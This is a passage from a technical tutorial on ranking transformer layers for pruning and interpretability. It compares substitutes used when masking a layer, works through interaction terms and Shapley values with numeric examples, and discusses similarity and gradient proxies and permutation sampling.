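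Skipping the layer leaves the stream at (0, 5), which normalisation turns into (0, 1). The mask removed only the first number, but the second now reaches the next layer at 2.6 times its usual size. That layer was trained on inputs like (0.92, 0.38), so this input is off distribution and the layer's output may be useless or harmful. The layer adds that output to the stream, which changes the input to the layer after it. The loss therefore reflects both the missing (12, 0) and any errors that follow in later layers.

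Mean replacement usually keeps the stream closer to its normal size and direction, but the mean may be a vector the layer never produces. For example, the varying layer above always adds 1 or −1, and its mean is zero, which the layer never adds. Resampling uses a vector the layer does produce, but that vector may not fit with the rest of the stream. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how combining natural values can give an unnatural result. If the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies 1.41 from the centre.

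Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of altering activations, and all three produced vectors that differed measurably from natural ones. They did not test whole-layer masking. They argue that the difference is often harmless. If the altered vector is h + v, where h is the natural part and v the unnatural part, and the next weight matrix W gives Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and v has no effect. The change is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave unused, and the model can then produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases in which the harmful interventions are known in advance, so researchers can score methods for detecting them.

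Li and Janson doubt that being "off distribution" is the right objection to replacement values for internal components. A neuron's value usually follows almost exactly from the values of the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination the model has never processed. They divide the damage into deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false or inconsistent information. If a classifier relies on a single component to tell two equally likely inputs apart, deleting that information should lead it to give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's value from the other input instead makes the classifier assign probability 1 to the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite.

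On this account, any loss increase a substitute causes beyond that of the best constant is spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the input and does less harm. This makes optimal ablation attractive, but the argument depends on what counts as a contribution. By this definition, the constant layer's whole score of 0.535 under skipping is spoofing, because the layer carries no information about the input. Yet the model plainly needs something to supply the 3 that the layer outputs. The score therefore matters for finding which layers the model can run without, but not for finding which layers carry information about the text.

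Li and Janson acknowledge other limits of optimal ablation. If a component always conveys strong, exact information, there may be no constant that represents uncertainty between the possible values, so some spoofing remains. Optimising the constant could also activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task. They also consider switching components off at random during training, so that later layers learn to treat zero as "absent". Zero would then be a fair substitute, but this training would produce a different model, probably with more redundancy among its components.

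Masking several layers makes any substitute fitted to the intact model less accurate. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, though the map had 6.3 million parameters and the block had 218 million. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised perplexity by 151, and the share of variation in a block's output that a linear map could reproduce fell from 94% to 60%. Each replacement changes the inputs to the next block, so later blocks behave less linearly than they did on normal inputs. Means and constants taken from the intact model should also become less accurate in the heavily masked coalitions used to compute Shapley values.

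### How far the scores move

Li and Janson measured the effect on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 blocks. The task was to finish a sentence in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, so the right next word is the recipient's name. They masked the 144 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and the 12 feed-forward layers one at a time.

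| Substitute | Average score | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Best-constant score as a share of this one (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Another input | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |

Replacing a typical component with a well-chosen constant instead of zero lowers its score by about eight-ninths. The ranking changes too. The rank correlation between zero and matched prompts is only 0.590, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Li and Janson consider matched prompts the best of the older methods where the pairs are available, but they are still only one choice of substitute, so the correlation doesn't show which method is right. Even the two methods that agree best differ greatly on some components. The median component scores nearly the same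 under both, but the average is more than eight times higher with matched prompts, so a few components must account for most of the gap.

The substitute seems to matter more when a mask removes most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* tested the components its method had identified as responsible for a prediction. Replacing those components with zeros, means or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When the experiment kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The figure for zeros is misleadingly high because zeroing also removed the components that normally push against the prediction. Shapley values use many masks that remove most of the network, so they may well depend more on the substitute than single-layer scores do.

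The choice of substitute does not always change which component ranks first. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small ranked first out of 24 groups of components on a test of factual recall, whether the experimenters used zero, the mean or a swap between inputs. The size of the effects still depended on the substitute, and agreement about first place is only weak evidence of agreement in the middle of a ranking, where an engineer looks for layers to cut.

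Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why a single substitute can do such different things on different inputs. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge true or false, each true statement paired with a false one that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Setting such a neuron to a value v gives what they call a dose:

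λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the signal, and −1 replaces it with the signal from the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron takes the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. This is beyond both "signal removed" and "signal reversed", because zero is lower than the neuron's value on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

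When true and false statements were equally common, mean replacement gave a dose close to zero on average, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on individual pairs. When Ahmad and colleagues also tried the sentence-completion task on GPT-2 small, the mean fell outside the natural range of −1 to 1 on 8% of pairs for one of the two main heads and 40% for the other. Resampling from a balanced set of statements has a nearly equal chance of causing no change or full reversal.

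The size of the change made to one unit also affects what other units appear to do. On true statements, one later neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the margin in favour of the right answer by 1.42 in the intact model. After the experimenters replaced the earlier neurons' values with those from the paired false statements, it raised the margin by 0.47. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of such shifts. They add that this result doesn't carry over to deletion, which tends to shrink the residual stream.

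These two studies cover neurons, heads, directions in the stream and feed-forward layers, so the effect on rankings of whole blocks could be larger or smaller. Siddiqui and colleagues removed blocks from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in a fixed order and added back each block's mean output. At some stages, this gave accuracy on MMLU exam questions at least five percentage points higher than skipping the blocks entirely. The fitted adapters did no better than the mean on Llama and worse on Mistral, perhaps because they overfitted their training text. Neither method changed the point at which accuracy collapsed. Koshil and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for their table model under both deletion and substitution.

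### When skipping is the right test

If an engineer deletes a layer and ships the rest of the model, the later layers will receive unfamiliar inputs and users will get the resulting errors. The measurement should then include this damage, which a researcher may want to exclude and mean replacement would hide. *Thinking Sparks!* defends replacement with zeros on similar grounds for attention heads. It tested whether a model's benchmark results depend on certain heads being there at all, and the versions of mean replacement it tried often barely separated one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large drop in benchmark results only as a sign that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

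Skipping layers is the wrong test if the engineer plans to repair the model afterwards, because the repair changes which layers are best to remove. Su and colleagues searched exhaustively over groups of layers. When they removed four or more groups without repair, the best set was always split into two or three separate runs. With a linear map fitted across each gap, the best set was one continuous block, or a block and one further run. Choosing layers by plain deletion and then repairing the model gave a result 5% to 33% worse than choosing them with the repair in place.

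Retraining also changes how much removing a layer raises perplexity. In *No Free Swap* (2026), 200 steps of light retraining reversed 48% to 60% of the perplexity increase that pruning had caused in Qwen3-8B. If some layers are easier to retrain around than others, ranking layers by skipping them will give the wrong order for choosing which to prune before retraining.

### Matching the substitute to the question

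| Question | Substitute |
|---|---|
| What happens if the layer is deleted and nothing else changes? | Skip |
| What happens if it is deleted and the model repaired? | The planned repair, fitted again for each set of layers |
| How much does the model need the layer's response to the particular text? | Best constant, or the mean as a cheaper version |
| What happens if the layer carries information from the wrong text? | Resampling |
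| Which layers carry one specific fact, such as a name? | Matched prompts |
| What does the layer do that a linear function of its input can't? | Fitted linear map |

Compute limits the choice of replacement, especially for Shapley values. Skipping a layer or replacing its output with the mean needs no fitting, and one pass over the data gives the means for every layer. Resampling needs enough draws to average out the noise. The best constant for a layer depends on which other layers are masked, and Li and Janson found it impractical to optimise constants separately for every candidate in some of their searches. An exact Shapley calculation over 16 groups would need 65,536 optimisations. Fitting each constant once, with all the other layers intact, is feasible, but those constants may not be the best under other masks.

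If skipping a layer gives it a low single-layer score, there is no need to fit a constant. Zero is one of the constants that optimal ablation could choose, so the best constant never scores higher than skipping on the same loss and data. In *No Free Swap*, skipping layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity from 19.19 to 20.17, or 0.05 nats of loss, so the best constant would give that layer a score of at most 0.05. A high score under skipping is ambiguous, so layers with high scores are worth testing again with the mean or a fitted constant.

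## Masking one layer at a time

The simplest ranking by masking removes one layer, measures the damage, puts the layer back and moves on to the next:

1. Choose the calibration tokens and run the intact model on them.
2. Mask layer 1, run the model on the same tokens, and subtract the intact loss from the new loss. The difference is the single-layer score of layer 1, or c(1) for short.
3. Restore layer 1 and repeat step 2 for each of the other layers.

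A model with L layers takes L + 1 evaluations, one with each layer masked and one with the model intact, so 32 blocks take 33. *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ranked the blocks of LLaMA-7B this way. It compared the perplexities of the masked models directly, which gives the same order as comparing the changes in loss. The intact run doesn't affect the ranking, but it is needed to tell whether the lowest score is 0.01 nats or 0.5.

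The intact and masked models have to be run on the same tokens because some texts are much harder to predict than others. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.40 on one passage and 2.60 on another, and masking a certain layer adds 0.02 on both. Running the intact model on the first passage and the masked model on the second gives a score of 0.22, eleven times the correct value. Keeping the loss on every sequence, as Su and colleagues did, and not just the mean also lets the analyst resample the sequences and check whether the ranking of two layers holds.

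Masking a layer doesn't affect the layers before it, so a program that has stored the residual stream from the intact run can start each masked run at the layer after the masked one. For a model with 32 layers, the masked runs then take 496 layer computations in total instead of 992.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) masked the last block of Llama 2 7B and then each of its two parts. They used 100 samples from PG19, a collection of old books. The loss increases here are calculated from their perplexities.

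| Masked part of the last block | Perplexity | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 | 0 |
| Attention layer | 7.65 | 0.007 |
| Feed-forward layer | 12.35 | 0.486 |
| Both | 13.37 | 0.565 |

The two single-layer scores add up to 0.492, but masking both parts costs 0.565. The other 0.073 nats appear only when both are missing.

### From loss increases to Shapley values

That 0.073 is an interaction term. The interaction term μ(R) is the part of the loss increase from masking R that no smaller subset of R accounts for. For a single layer, μ(i) is just c(i). For a pair, it is

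μ(i, j) = c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j)

For three layers, subtracting the loss increases of all three pairs takes away each layer's own effect twice, so the formula adds the single-layer scores back once:

μ(i, j, k) = c(i, j, k) − c(i, j) − c(i, k) − c(j, k) + c(i) + c(j) + c(k)

This pattern of alternating signs is inclusion and exclusion. For a set R of any size,

μ(R) = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) c(T), over all subsets T of R

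This is the Möbius transform. It loses no information, because summing μ(T) over all subsets T of R recovers c(R). A positive term means that masking the group raises the loss more than expected from its smaller subsets, and a negative term means that it raises the loss less.

The Shapley value uses v, the model's performance with a given set of layers kept, but c gives the same values. Suppose an analyst masks the layers one after another until none is left. If the set R is already gone when layer i's turn comes, masking i raises the loss by

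c(R ∪ {i}) − c(R) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S is the set of layers still present after i goes. The right-hand side is also what layer i contributes if the analyst starts from the empty model and adds the layers back in reverse order. Every order has exactly one reverse, so the average over all orders is the same for removing layers as for adding them. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, give this identity and point out that other ways of weighting the orders need not share the result.

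Now write c(R ∪ {i}) and c(R) as sums of interaction terms. The terms for sets without i appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves

c(R ∪ {i}) − c(R) = Σ μ(T ∪ {i}), over all subsets T of R

A group's interaction term therefore counts towards layer i only if every other member of the group has gone before i. In a random order, each member of a group of |R| layers is equally likely to go last, so this happens with probability 1/|R|. Averaging over all orders gives

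φ_i = Σ μ(R) / |R|, over all sets R that contain i

The beginning of the sum, written out, is

φ_i = c(i) + ½ (terms for pairs containing i) + ⅓ (terms for triples containing i) + …

The single-layer, or leave-one-out, score is the first term in a layer's Shapley value. In a 32-layer model, about 2.1 billion sets of layers contain any given layer, and the leave-one-out score uses one of them.

If layers don't interact, every term after the first is zero, so each layer's Shapley value equals its single-layer score. A layer's marginal contributions are then all identical, so any other weighted average of them gives the same number, as *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes in a study of how to value stored memories.

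Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claim to prove that leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values in any game, apart from a degenerate case. They split the Shapley average into the leave-one-out score, with weight 1/n, and a remainder from all the smaller coalitions, and conclude that the two measures differ whenever the remainder isn't zero. That doesn't follow, because if a layer adds the same amount w to every coalition, the remainder is (n − 1)w/n, and the Shapley value and leave-one-out score both equal w. Their conclusion is still right for real networks, since layers interact.

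*Explaining by Removing* (2020) distinguishes leave-one-out scores from Shapley values by a single axiom, efficiency, which leave-one-out scores fail. Both satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null-player condition.

### Who gets the interaction

The formula divides each interaction term equally among the members of the group. Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, treat this as the essence of the Shapley value, which they describe as a way to project the joint effects of groups onto individual parts. According to *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024), the usual justification is that a joint effect cannot be attributed to any single member, so it should be divided equally among them all.

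This is a convention, and it can matter a lot for a layer with a small individual score. If the two parts of Llama's last block are the only players, each gets half of the 0.073, and the attention layer's score rises more than sixfold, from 0.007 to 0.043. Herin and colleagues study an alternative, proportional values, which divide a pair's joint effect in proportion to the members' individual effects. Under that rule the attention layer would get only about 0.008. Both rules divide the whole 0.565, so efficiency alone is not a reason to prefer either one.

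The sign of an interaction term depends on whether the count starts from the intact model or the empty one. In the two-layer model used to introduce the Shapley value, masking the layers of the intact model raises the loss by 2 and 1 separately and by 7 together. The interaction term is therefore +4, and the Shapley values are 2 + 2 = 4 and 1 + 2 = 3. Adding the layers to the empty model lowers the loss by 6 and 5 separately but by only 7 together. The interaction term is then −4, and the Shapley values are again 6 − 2 = 4 and 5 − 2 = 3. Both counts describe two layers that can partly replace each other, so a paper that expands v will report a negative interaction where a paper that expands c reports a positive one.

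Whether layers interact at all depends on whether the effect of masking is measured in loss or in perplexity, so additive effects in one are no evidence of additive effects in the other. Suppose masking either of two layers adds ln 2 to the loss, and masking both adds 2 ln 2. The layers do not interact in loss. But masking either one doubles the perplexity and masking both quadruples it. These are increases of 100% and 300% over the intact model, so the interaction in perplexity is 300% − 100% − 100% = 100%. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives the general rule when effects multiply like this: a group's interaction term is the product of its members' individual increases.

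### Four layers worked through

Here are invented loss increases for three layers of a model. Masking a fourth layer, D, adds 0.2 to the loss increase, whichever other layers are masked.

| Masked | Loss increase c | Interaction term μ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 4.0 | 4.0 − 4.0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| A and C | 4.0 | 4.0 − 4.0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
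| A, B and C | 4.5 | 4.5 − 4.0 − 4.0 − 1.0 + 4.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.3 |

Su and colleagues call a layer critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Layer A is critical, since removing it multiplies perplexity by about 55. The model is then so broken that removing B as well makes no difference, which explains the −0.1. Layers B and C can substitute for each other, so removing either one raises the loss only a little, while removing both raises it by 1.0. Layer D has an interaction term of 0.2 by itself and zero in every larger set.

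Dividing each term among its members gives the Shapley values:

| Layer | Own term | Half of each pair | Third of the triple | Shapley value | Single-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | −0.05 − 0.05 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.05 + 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.05 + 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | | | 4.7 | 4.4 |

The Shapley values sum to 4.7, the loss increase when all four layers are masked. Both methods rank A first, but D ranks second by single-layer scores and last by Shapley values.

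Suppose an engineer has to drop two layers. Layers B and C have the lowest single-layer scores, but dropping both raises the loss by 1.0 nat, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7. Layer D has the lowest Shapley value, and B and C tie for the next lowest. Dropping D and either B or C raises the loss by 0.3 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 1.35, and no pair raises the loss by less.

If the engineer has to drop only one layer, the leave-one-out scores are a better guide than the Shapley values. Dropping B or C raises the loss by 0.1, while dropping D, which has the lowest Shapley value, raises it by 0.2. The leave-one-out score measures exactly how the loss changes when one layer is removed, and averaging in other coalitions can only make that measurement less accurate.

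Shapley values don't guarantee the best pair either. If D added 0.4 instead of 0.2, with everything else unchanged, B and C would still have Shapley values of 0.35 each but would now be the lowest two. Dropping layers by Shapley value would therefore also remove B and C, which raises the loss by 1.0 nat, although removing B and D would raise it by only 0.5. B's value includes 0.4 from its interaction with C, which adds to the loss only if C is removed too. The Shapley values of B and C add up to 0.7, which doesn't match the loss increase from removing that pair or any other set of layers. Efficiency guarantees such a match only for the sum over all the layers.

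Scoring the remaining layers again after each removal fixes both versions of the example. Once B is gone, dropping C would add 0.9 and dropping D would add 0.2 or 0.4, so D goes next. This method takes more runs: in eight settings across four models, Su and colleagues needed an average of 303 masked models for a search of this kind, compared with 34 for one round of single-layer scores. With linear repair applied in both methods, choosing every layer from the one round gave a perplexity 21% higher on average than the search did, and 73% higher in the worst case.

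### Stand-ins based on similarity

Several popular scores don't involve masking. They need at most one forward run of the intact model and one backward pass (the gradient calculation used in training), however many layers the model has. In the table, a is the layer's output at a token, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after the layer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

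| Score for layer l | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block Influence | Mean of 1 − cos(h_(l−1), h_l) over all tokens | One forward run |
| Angular distance | Angle between h_(l−1) and h_l, divided by π, at the last token of each text | One forward run |
| Taylor | Mean absolute value of g · a | One forward run, one backward pass |
| Fisher | Sum of (g · a)² over tokens | One forward run, one backward pass |
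| Magnitude | Sum of the absolute values of the layer's weights | No runs |

Choosing layers by Block Influence is faster than masking them one at a time, but it saves little time when the calibration text is short. On Llama 3.1 8B, Su and colleagues took one second to choose layers by Block Influence and 384 seconds to search through 319 masked models, or 1.2 seconds per model. At that rate, masking each layer once would take about 40 seconds. The difference grows with longer texts and deeper models.

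Men and colleagues introduced Block Influence in 2024, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the formula as a way to find redundant layers. The idea is that a layer has changed the stream little if its output points in nearly the same direction as its input, so removing that layer should do little harm. Men and colleagues plotted each layer's score against the model's perplexity after removing that layer and found a positive correlation.

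Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, spell out the assumption behind similarity scores. If the layers' outputs were numerous and independent, dropping one from the sum would hardly matter. Since each output depends on the earlier ones, Gromov and colleagues also assume that the stream changes slowly from one layer to the next:

h_l ≈ h_(l−1) + ε, with ε small compared with the stream

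Under this assumption, the layer after the deleted one receives nearly its usual input and produces nearly its usual output. But they warn that even a small change affects every later layer, so deleting an early layer should do more damage than deleting a late one. A similarity score measures the change only where the layer adds its output, so it misses the effect on later layers.

The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. Suppose the stream is (10, 0, 0), and layer A would add (0, 1, 0) while layer B would add (0, 0, 1). Either addition turns the stream by about 0.1 radians, so both layers have a Block Influence of 0.005. If nothing later in the network uses the second number but the head relies on the third, removing A is harmless, while removing B could be disastrous.

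Angular distance also misses changes in length. *FinerCut* (2024) objects that it is zero for two vectors with the same direction but different lengths. Ignoring length is partly reasonable in a transformer, since the next layer rescales its input anyway, but later outputs turn a longer stream less. For example, a layer that lengthens the stream from (10, 0) to (15, 0) scores zero. If the next layer adds (0, 3), it turns the longer stream by 0.20 radians, compared with 0.29 for the original.

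Angular distance uses only the last token because only that token's vector depends on the whole text. Gromov and colleagues compare the stream before and after a run of n layers to score the whole block for removal. With n = 1, the method scores single layers. Angle and cosine can rank layers differently because 1 − cos grows roughly with the square of a small angle, though Gromov and colleagues don't expect the choice to matter much. Suppose one layer turns every token by 0.2 radians, and another turns one token in ten by 1 radian and leaves the rest unchanged. Block Influence is 0.020 for the first layer and 0.046 for the second, while the average angular distances are 0.064 and 0.032.

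*No Free Swap* argues that similarity of vectors is different from similarity of function. In Qwen3-8B, removing the one layer picked by a related similarity measure raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the layer picked by a test of the model's output raised it by 2.5%.

### Stand-ins based on gradients

Gradient scores estimate the loss change itself. Put the switch m back in front of the layer's output and let it take any value from 1 (intact) to 0 (skipped). If the loss is a smooth function L(m), a Taylor expansion around the intact model gives

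c(l) = L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1) + ½ L″(1)

The slope L′(1) is the mean of g · a over the tokens, and a single backward pass computes g for every layer. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the first-order version for one activation in an image network. Unlike a similarity score, g reflects everything the later layers do with a small change.

The average slope is a poor measure of a layer's importance because training leaves it close to zero for every layer, including the essential ones. Multiplying a layer's output by m has the same effect as scaling the layer's last weight matrix, so if a slightly larger or smaller m would lower the loss, training would probably have made that change already.

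Researchers get around this in two ways. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) takes the absolute value of the first-order change, so that positive and negative changes in different examples don't cancel. The other way is to drop the slope and estimate the curvature L″(1). Computing curvature directly takes a lot of computation, so *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) replaces it with products of gradients. The Fisher score uses the same idea, and *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018) derives it as a principled form of the 2016 method.

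Su and colleagues prove the link between squared gradients and curvature. They measure how far a change δ in the stream moves the model's predictions from the intact model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. At δ = 0 the divergence is zero, and so is its slope, because zero is its minimum. Its curvature there equals the squared gradients of the log-probabilities, averaged over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The practical score uses the tokens in the text instead, which gives the same result if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. It also ignores the curvature between different token positions. Su and colleagues apply the score to the error left after a repair. For plain deletion, δ is −a.

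The earlier model with a constant layer and a varying layer shows how accurate these estimates are. Its probabilities are exactly right, so it meets the condition on frequencies.

| Measure | Constant layer | Varying layer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss increase when skipped | 0.535 | 0.027 |
| Average slope | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value of g · a | 0.368 | 0.123 |
| Half the mean of (g · a)² | 0.276 | 0.031 |

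The average slope gives no information about either layer's importance. The other two scores rank the layers correctly, but the absolute value is only three times as high for the constant layer as for the varying one, although skipping the constant layer does twenty times as much damage. The squared score is close to the true figure for the varying layer, whose removal is a small change, but only half the true figure for the constant layer. A Taylor expansion relies on the shape of the loss near the intact model, and removing an important layer moves the model far from that point, so the estimates are least reliable for the layers at the top of the ranking.

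Some versions use weights instead of outputs. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim and colleagues multiply every weight in a block by its gradient and add up the absolute values. Setting all of a block's weights to zero is the same as skipping the block, so this score does estimate the effect of skipping it. But zeroing the last matrix of a feed-forward layer already makes the layer's output zero, so adding terms for the earlier matrices counts part of the effect more than once. The magnitude score leaves out the gradients and assumes that small weights matter less. Both scores were low for the early blocks, although removing those blocks severely damaged the model, so Kim and colleagues always kept the first four and last two blocks when they used these scores.

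All the stand-ins approximate the single-layer score, which is the first term of the Shapley value. Gradients could also roughly approximate the next term, the interaction between two layers. With switches m_i and m_j on the layers, the interaction μ(i, j) is approximately the mixed second derivative of the loss, ∂²L/∂m_i∂m_j, and the Fisher approximation to that derivative is the mean of (g_i · a_i)(g_j · a_j). For the constant and varying layers, the Fisher approximation gives −0.131, while the true interaction is −0.096. Adding half of the true interaction to the varying layer's score of 0.027 gives its Shapley value of −0.021.

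## Computing Shapley values exactly or by random sampling

Computing a Shapley value exactly requires measuring the loss under every mask, which is feasible for about a dozen layers or groups of layers. With 32 separate layers, the practical option is to run a sample of the masks and estimate the Shapley values from those.

### Every mask of a 12-layer model

Koshil and colleagues did the exact calculation for TabPFNv2, a 12-layer transformer that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. They ran all 4,096 masks on each of 47 datasets, 34 with categories as labels and 13 with numbers. They then repeated the runs with each masked layer replaced by an adapter, a small network trained on the same dataset to reproduce the layer's output from its input. This made about 385,000 tests in total. Some of the larger datasets took more than a day, so they used only one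 split of each dataset into training and test rows.

For tasks that predict categories, the value of a masked model was its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. For tasks that predict numbers, the value was minus the root mean squared error. Once all 4,096 results are stored, the Shapley values can be computed without running the model again.

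When layers were deleted, the first one (layer 0 in the paper) mattered far more than any other. When they were replaced with adapters, the first three were among the safest to replace, and the last was the most important to keep. Koshil and colleagues explain that this can happen when a layer does something simple but essential, because an adapter can learn a simple function, while deletion leaves nothing in the layer's place.

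The values also differed so much between datasets that Koshil and colleagues conclude there is no universal order for removing layers. They ran every mask, so none of that spread comes from sampling masks. Some of it may come from the limited number of test rows, and a single split can't separate this from real differences between the tasks. Also, if deleting the first layer brings a model's AUC close to 0.5, the half of all masks without that layer provide little information about the other 11.

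Koshil and colleagues compared the exact results with several proxies that take less compute, including the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, the size of the change a layer makes relative to the stream, and the error left by its adapter. None reliably predicted the effect of removing layers, and they consistently indicated that the first layer was safe to delete. Only AUC measured on held-out rows was a useful guide.

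Greedy search using that AUC did fairly well. With adapters, it kept more than 90% of the best possible AUC for up to eight replaced layers, but with deletion its results fell sharply after six layers. The 90% standard is looser than it sounds because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If the best AUC is 0.90, then 0.81 meets the standard, although it is almost a quarter of the way from 0.90 down to 0.5.

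### Sampling random orders

Going from 12 layers to 32 multiplies the number of masks by about a million. Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random few:

1. Run the intact model on the calibration text and record its loss.
2. Put the layers in a random order.
3. Mask the first layer in the order and record how much the loss rises. Leave it masked, mask the second layer, and record the further rise. Continue until no layers are left.
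4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders. Each layer's estimate is the average of its m rises.

*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 1960 study of the electoral college by Mann and Shapley. It also notes that the sequence saves work because each run completes the measurement of one layer and starts the measurement of the next. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the procedure would be the exact Shapley value.

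A single random order can make equally important layers look unequal, as the four-layer example from the previous section shows. In that example, A is critical, B and C can stand in for each other, and D always adds 0.2. If the order is B, D, A, C, the loss rises by 0.1, 0.2, 3.9 and 0.5. These rises add up to the correct total of 4.7, as they do in every order. But the rise for C is five times the rise for B, although both layers have a Shapley value of 0.35.

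More orders average this out. The standard error of a layer's estimate is s/√m, where m is the number of orders sampled and s is the standard deviation of the layer's rises across orders. B's rise is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on which layers come before it, so s is 0.31. After 100 orders the standard error is 0.031, and halving it would take 400. D's rise is always 0.2, so one order is enough. In practice the analyst estimates s from the sampled rises. The 1,000 orders that Dixit and colleagues sampled for Mixtral's experts give a standard error of about 3% of s.

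A ranking depends on the differences between layers, which have their own standard error. The analyst calculates it by subtracting one layer's rise from the other's within each order and using the standard deviation of those differences. Layers that can replace each other need more orders than their separate standard errors suggest, because whichever is masked second is assigned the rise from losing both. For B and C, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.59, but it would be 0.45 if their rises were independent.

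There are also guarantees that don't require an estimate of s, but they are too cautious to plan with. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), whose players are training examples, proves a bound of this kind. A step in the proof implies that

m ≥ (2r²/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

orders keep the error of all n players below ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that no single contribution exceeds r in either direction. For 32 layers, with r = 10 nats, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 143,000 orders. If s is 1 nat for every layer and the errors are roughly normal, about 1,000 orders would do the same job.

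### Running each order backwards

A common improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse. The reverse of B, D, A, C is C, A, D, B, and its rises are 0.1 for C, 3.9 for A, 0.2 for D and 0.5 for B. Averaging the rises from the two orders gives 3.9 for A, 0.3 for both B and C, and 0.2 for D. The exact values are 3.8 for A, 0.35 for both B and C, and 0.2 for D.

One pair of orders gets this close because each order gives a group's whole interaction term to the member that leaves last. With two layers, the one that leaves last in one order leaves first in the reverse, so averaging the two orders splits the term equally, as the Shapley value does. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values whenever no group of three or more players interacts. The remaining error in the example comes from the −0.3 term for A, B and C.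 Averaging the two orders gave half of it to B and half to C, but each of the three layers should have received a third.

This result also provides a check that takes little compute. If two different orders, each averaged with its reverse on the same text, give different values, some larger groups of layers must be interacting.

The gain from pairing depends on ρ, the correlation between a layer's rise in an order and its rise in the reverse. The average of the two rises has variance s²(1 + ρ)/2, compared with s²/2 for two independent orders. For B, ρ is −0.90, so pairing cuts the standard error to less than a third with the same amount of computation.

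*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) notes that pairing reduces the variance exactly when a layer's contributions in the two orders are negatively correlated, and can increase it when they are positively correlated. Suppose masking any one of three layers raises the loss by 1, any two also by 1, and all three by 2. The first and last layers masked then contribute 1 each, and the middle one contributes 0. Reversing the order swaps the first and last layers but leaves the middle one in place, so each layer contributes the same amount as before and the second pass adds no information.

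Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing sampling methods on tree-based models for which they could compute exact Shapley values, and paired orders were clearly the most accurate. Their own method, which chooses a set of orders that differ as much as possible from one another, was even more accurate. However, the players in these tests were the columns of a table, and layers may well interact in larger groups than columns do.

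### Stopping early and sampling selectively

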